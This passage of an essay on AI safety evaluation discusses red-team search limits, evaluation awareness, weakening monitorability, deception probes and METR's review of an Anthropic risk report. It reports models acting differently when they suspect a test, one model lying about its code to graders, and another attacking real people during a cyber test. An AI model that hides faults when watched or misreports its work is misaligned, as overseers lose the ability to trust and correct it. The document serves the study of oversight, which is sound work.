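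An unsuccessful search does not put an upper limit on the failure rate, because the 3/n rule requires a random sample and attackers choose their prompts. Ten thousand failed attacks show only that those attackers found nothing with the methods and time they had. A team that gave up on the newer model after an hour might have reported that the model had no universal jailbreak. Whether an unsuccessful search is a severe test depends on how often searches of that kind find faults that exist.

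A company can search deliberately for new kinds of failure, then use random sampling to measure how common they are. But if developers fix each failure the search finds, the remaining ones will be mostly the kinds it misses. If the same team searches again and finds nothing, that is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

### When the model recognises the test

Random trials and deliberate searches both lose much of their value if the model can recognise a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behaves differently when it does. The 3/n limit on the failure rate then applies only to its behaviour in tests, and a search can miss faults that the model would show elsewhere.

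Researchers first noticed by accident that a model might recognize a test. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) recounts that Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model from 2024, wrote during a search task that an odd sentence may have been inserted "as a joke or to test if I was paying attention". Needham and colleagues later had nine models sort 1,000 transcripts into tests and real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best score was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents at work. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) notes that the best model still did worse than people.

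Newer models very often suspect that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The report is mainly about monitors, which are usually AI models that read an agent's actions and written reasoning and try to stop it before it does harm. The institute had warned in May that such oversight was likely to become harder. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), the technical paper behind the report, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are now weakening, some faster than they had expected.

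If 96% of faulty models suspect a test, testing would be almost useless in the worst case. Suppose a test catches 95% of faulty models that do not suspect it, but a model that suspects it always hides its fault. The test would then catch only 3.8% of faulty models, and a pass would lower the chance of a fault from 20% to just 19.4%. But a model may suspect a test without acting on that suspicion, so the company also needs to know how much the suspicion changes the model's behaviour.

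During safety audits of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's investigators looked for signs in the model's internal activity that it was aware of being tested, and a judge scored how closely these signs were connected to what the model did. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that this awareness appeared to shape a substantive choice in 43% of the transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without such an estimate, readers cannot tell how far to discount the audits.

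A small experiment on a related model, Claude Fable 5.2, suggests that the effect can be large. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) used a task that tempts a model to take a forbidden shortcut, and added one line to the prompt saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour.

| Model | Cheated without the line | Cheated with the line |
|---|---|---|
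| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The experiment took a couple of days and used a single task, and peralice calls the results very tentative. They do not show how often Fable 5.2 recognises an unannounced test. But the difference between the two models suggests that a company cannot assume its next model will react to tests as the last one did.

In other tests by peralice, Fable 5.2 cheated so rarely that the few cases the automatic graders flagged looked like grader errors, but closer inspection showed that the model had lied about which numbers were in its code. A tester who believed the model over the graders would have wrongly recorded it as honest.

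Developers often count how many times a model mentions being tested, but a model may not mention every test it recognises. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a more useful comparison. Beam's developers measured how often the language model mentioned being tested during most of their safety tests, and found that it did so no more often than in real use. However, they point out that a model's silence is not evidence that it is unaware of being tested.

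Researchers can study unspoken test awareness by training a model to show it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) discusses a model that adds labels called type hints to its code during tests but not in real use. The labels can show that the model has recognised a test even when it doesn't say so. Other researchers made this model add fewer labels by altering its internal activity to resemble its activity in real use. The same method might reveal how a real model behaves when it does not suspect a test, but a company would have no harmless label to show whether the alteration had worked.

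Bad behaviour in a test is still informative when the model suspects it is being tested, though good behaviour may not be. In July 2026, during one of the AI Security Institute's cybersecurity tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in simulations. The model often decided, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of a fault even if the model thinks that nothing is real. A model that can wrongly convince itself of this during a test might do the same outside one.

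### Whether testing can stand in for proof

In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) accept behavioural tests as evidence for narrow claims, such as a limit on a model's bias or on a particular ability. But they argue that such tests cannot show that a model has no hidden aims, because a model that conceals its aims during tests produces the same record as one without any. They examined 21 AI laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks and concluded that many of the newer ones call for evidence that problems of this kind are absent, which outside inspectors cannot provide.

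Their objection is conclusive for a model that conceals its aims perfectly. But many models with hidden aims might conceal them badly, and severe tests would catch some of those. Passing the tests would then make hidden aims less likely, without ruling them out. The objection is therefore strongest for the most capable models, which are probably also the best at concealment.

Seth and Sankarapu want inspectors to examine a model's internal activity as well, using tools such as linear probes, which are simple classifiers that look for patterns in that activity. They cite an experiment in which probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Most alarms could still be false. If one answer in a thousand is deceptive and the probe catches 99% of those, only about one in eleven flagged answers will be deceptive. Researchers also need known examples of deception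 to build and test a probe, so it may miss other kinds. Seth and Sankarapu concede that such methods are not yet mature enough to give conclusive results.

The history of science gives more reason for hope. Scientists have repeatedly made discoveries without an answer key or a proof that their theories were true. Experiments eliminated many wrong theories, and investors backed ideas that later worked. Researchers who cared about a problem spent years on it and published what they found. If people could reach the truth this way, AI agents might too, without their overseers having to know the answers in advance.

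The comparison with science has weaknesses. Some academic fields have published many findings that nobody could repeat, because researchers had learned what reviewers liked. Catching outright fraud can take a decade or more. Science seems to depend heavily on researchers who want to know the truth, and a company cannot assume that its AI agents do.

Bowkis and colleagues accept that science usually corrects its errors over time, but think this depends on researchers being able to test ideas and survive their mistakes. Self-correction has worked well in physics, where hypotheses are relatively easy to test, and less well in psychology. In AI safety, an overly optimistic assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous model before anyone finds the mistake. They conclude that research agents need to be reliable on the hardest judgments from the start.

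But the attack by Mythos 5 was a failure that people could learn from, since the institute reported no harm and was able to replay the situation many times. A gradual series of such failures would give safety research much of the feedback that aviation had. Those failures would help far less if a larger model suddenly developed dangerous abilities or aims.

Companies can also reduce the harm from mistakes, for instance by proving some properties of the systems around a model and testing the rest. They might prove that an agent's programs can send data out of its workspace only through one channel, then test the monitor that watches that channel. If the proof's assumptions held, they could let the agent fail inside the workspace and learn from the result. That would recover some of the safe trial and error that Bowkis and colleagues say is missing. But, as with the login proof, a dishonest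 agent could still succeed by persuading an employee to help.

### METR's review of a real risk assessment

Outside checks on safety claims appear uncommon. Navaie looked at ten AI alignment papers, and none cited an independent replication, audit or attack on its main claim. Because the sample is so small, the true share of papers that cite such a check could be as high as 28%.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, checked a much larger argument in October 2026. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assesses the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (those whose behaviour or aims conflict with what their developers intended). Anthropic rated this risk "low". A blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the previous rating was "very low". The company's argument consists of eight claims, most of them judgments of likelihood,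 and includes no proof. The table shows six of the claims.

| Claim | Anthropic's judgment |
|---|---|
| The models have strong abilities to act covertly | Unlikely |
| The models have severe misalignment that is pervasive and unknown | Very unlikely |
| Expected harm from known misalignment | Low |
| Expected harm from unknown severe misalignment that appears only in some contexts | Low |
| Safeguards and other factors would prevent catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment | Likely |
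| Safeguards and other factors would prevent catastrophe from unknown pervasive misalignment | Somewhat likely |

The other two claims are that Anthropic has considered enough ways for things to go wrong and that the risk of someone deliberately making a model misaligned is low.

Anthropic supports the second claim in the table with four kinds of evidence:

- its experience with earlier models
- its experience with training processes designed adversarially
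- the particular training that the new models received
- an assessment of the models' alignment

Anthropic judges that each of these makes such misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they could justify "very unlikely", provided they do not share a weakness. Test awareness might be a shared weakness, because a model that behaved well only in tests could mislead both the alignment assessment and the people who had worked with earlier models. Anthropic says its argument is limited by the possibility that test awareness is more common than it believes, and acknowledges that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

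In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic, as their best guess, that the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. However, they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

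In Mayo's terms, that last doubt means the assessment was not a severe test. If Anthropic would probably have written "low" even if the risk had been higher, the rating adds little to what people already believed. METR could still agree with the rating, because the models' limited abilities were a separate reason to think they would not cause a catastrophe.

The reviewers' evidence was limited to the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of their review, but it removed nothing, and METR kept all its conclusions. Examples in the internal version led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so someone who read only the published report would probably have been too reassured.

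METR had made similar criticisms before. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and doubted that the company's alignment assessment was sensitive enough, partly because of test awareness and partly because the assessment had missed some misbehaviour. It still agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about the possibility of AI taking over research and development.

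Better access can make such reviews more severe by letting reviewers look for evidence that the company did not select. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. Reviewers with that access could examine records and question staff.

As models improve, their limited ability also becomes a weaker reason to think they are safe. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive non-public data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.
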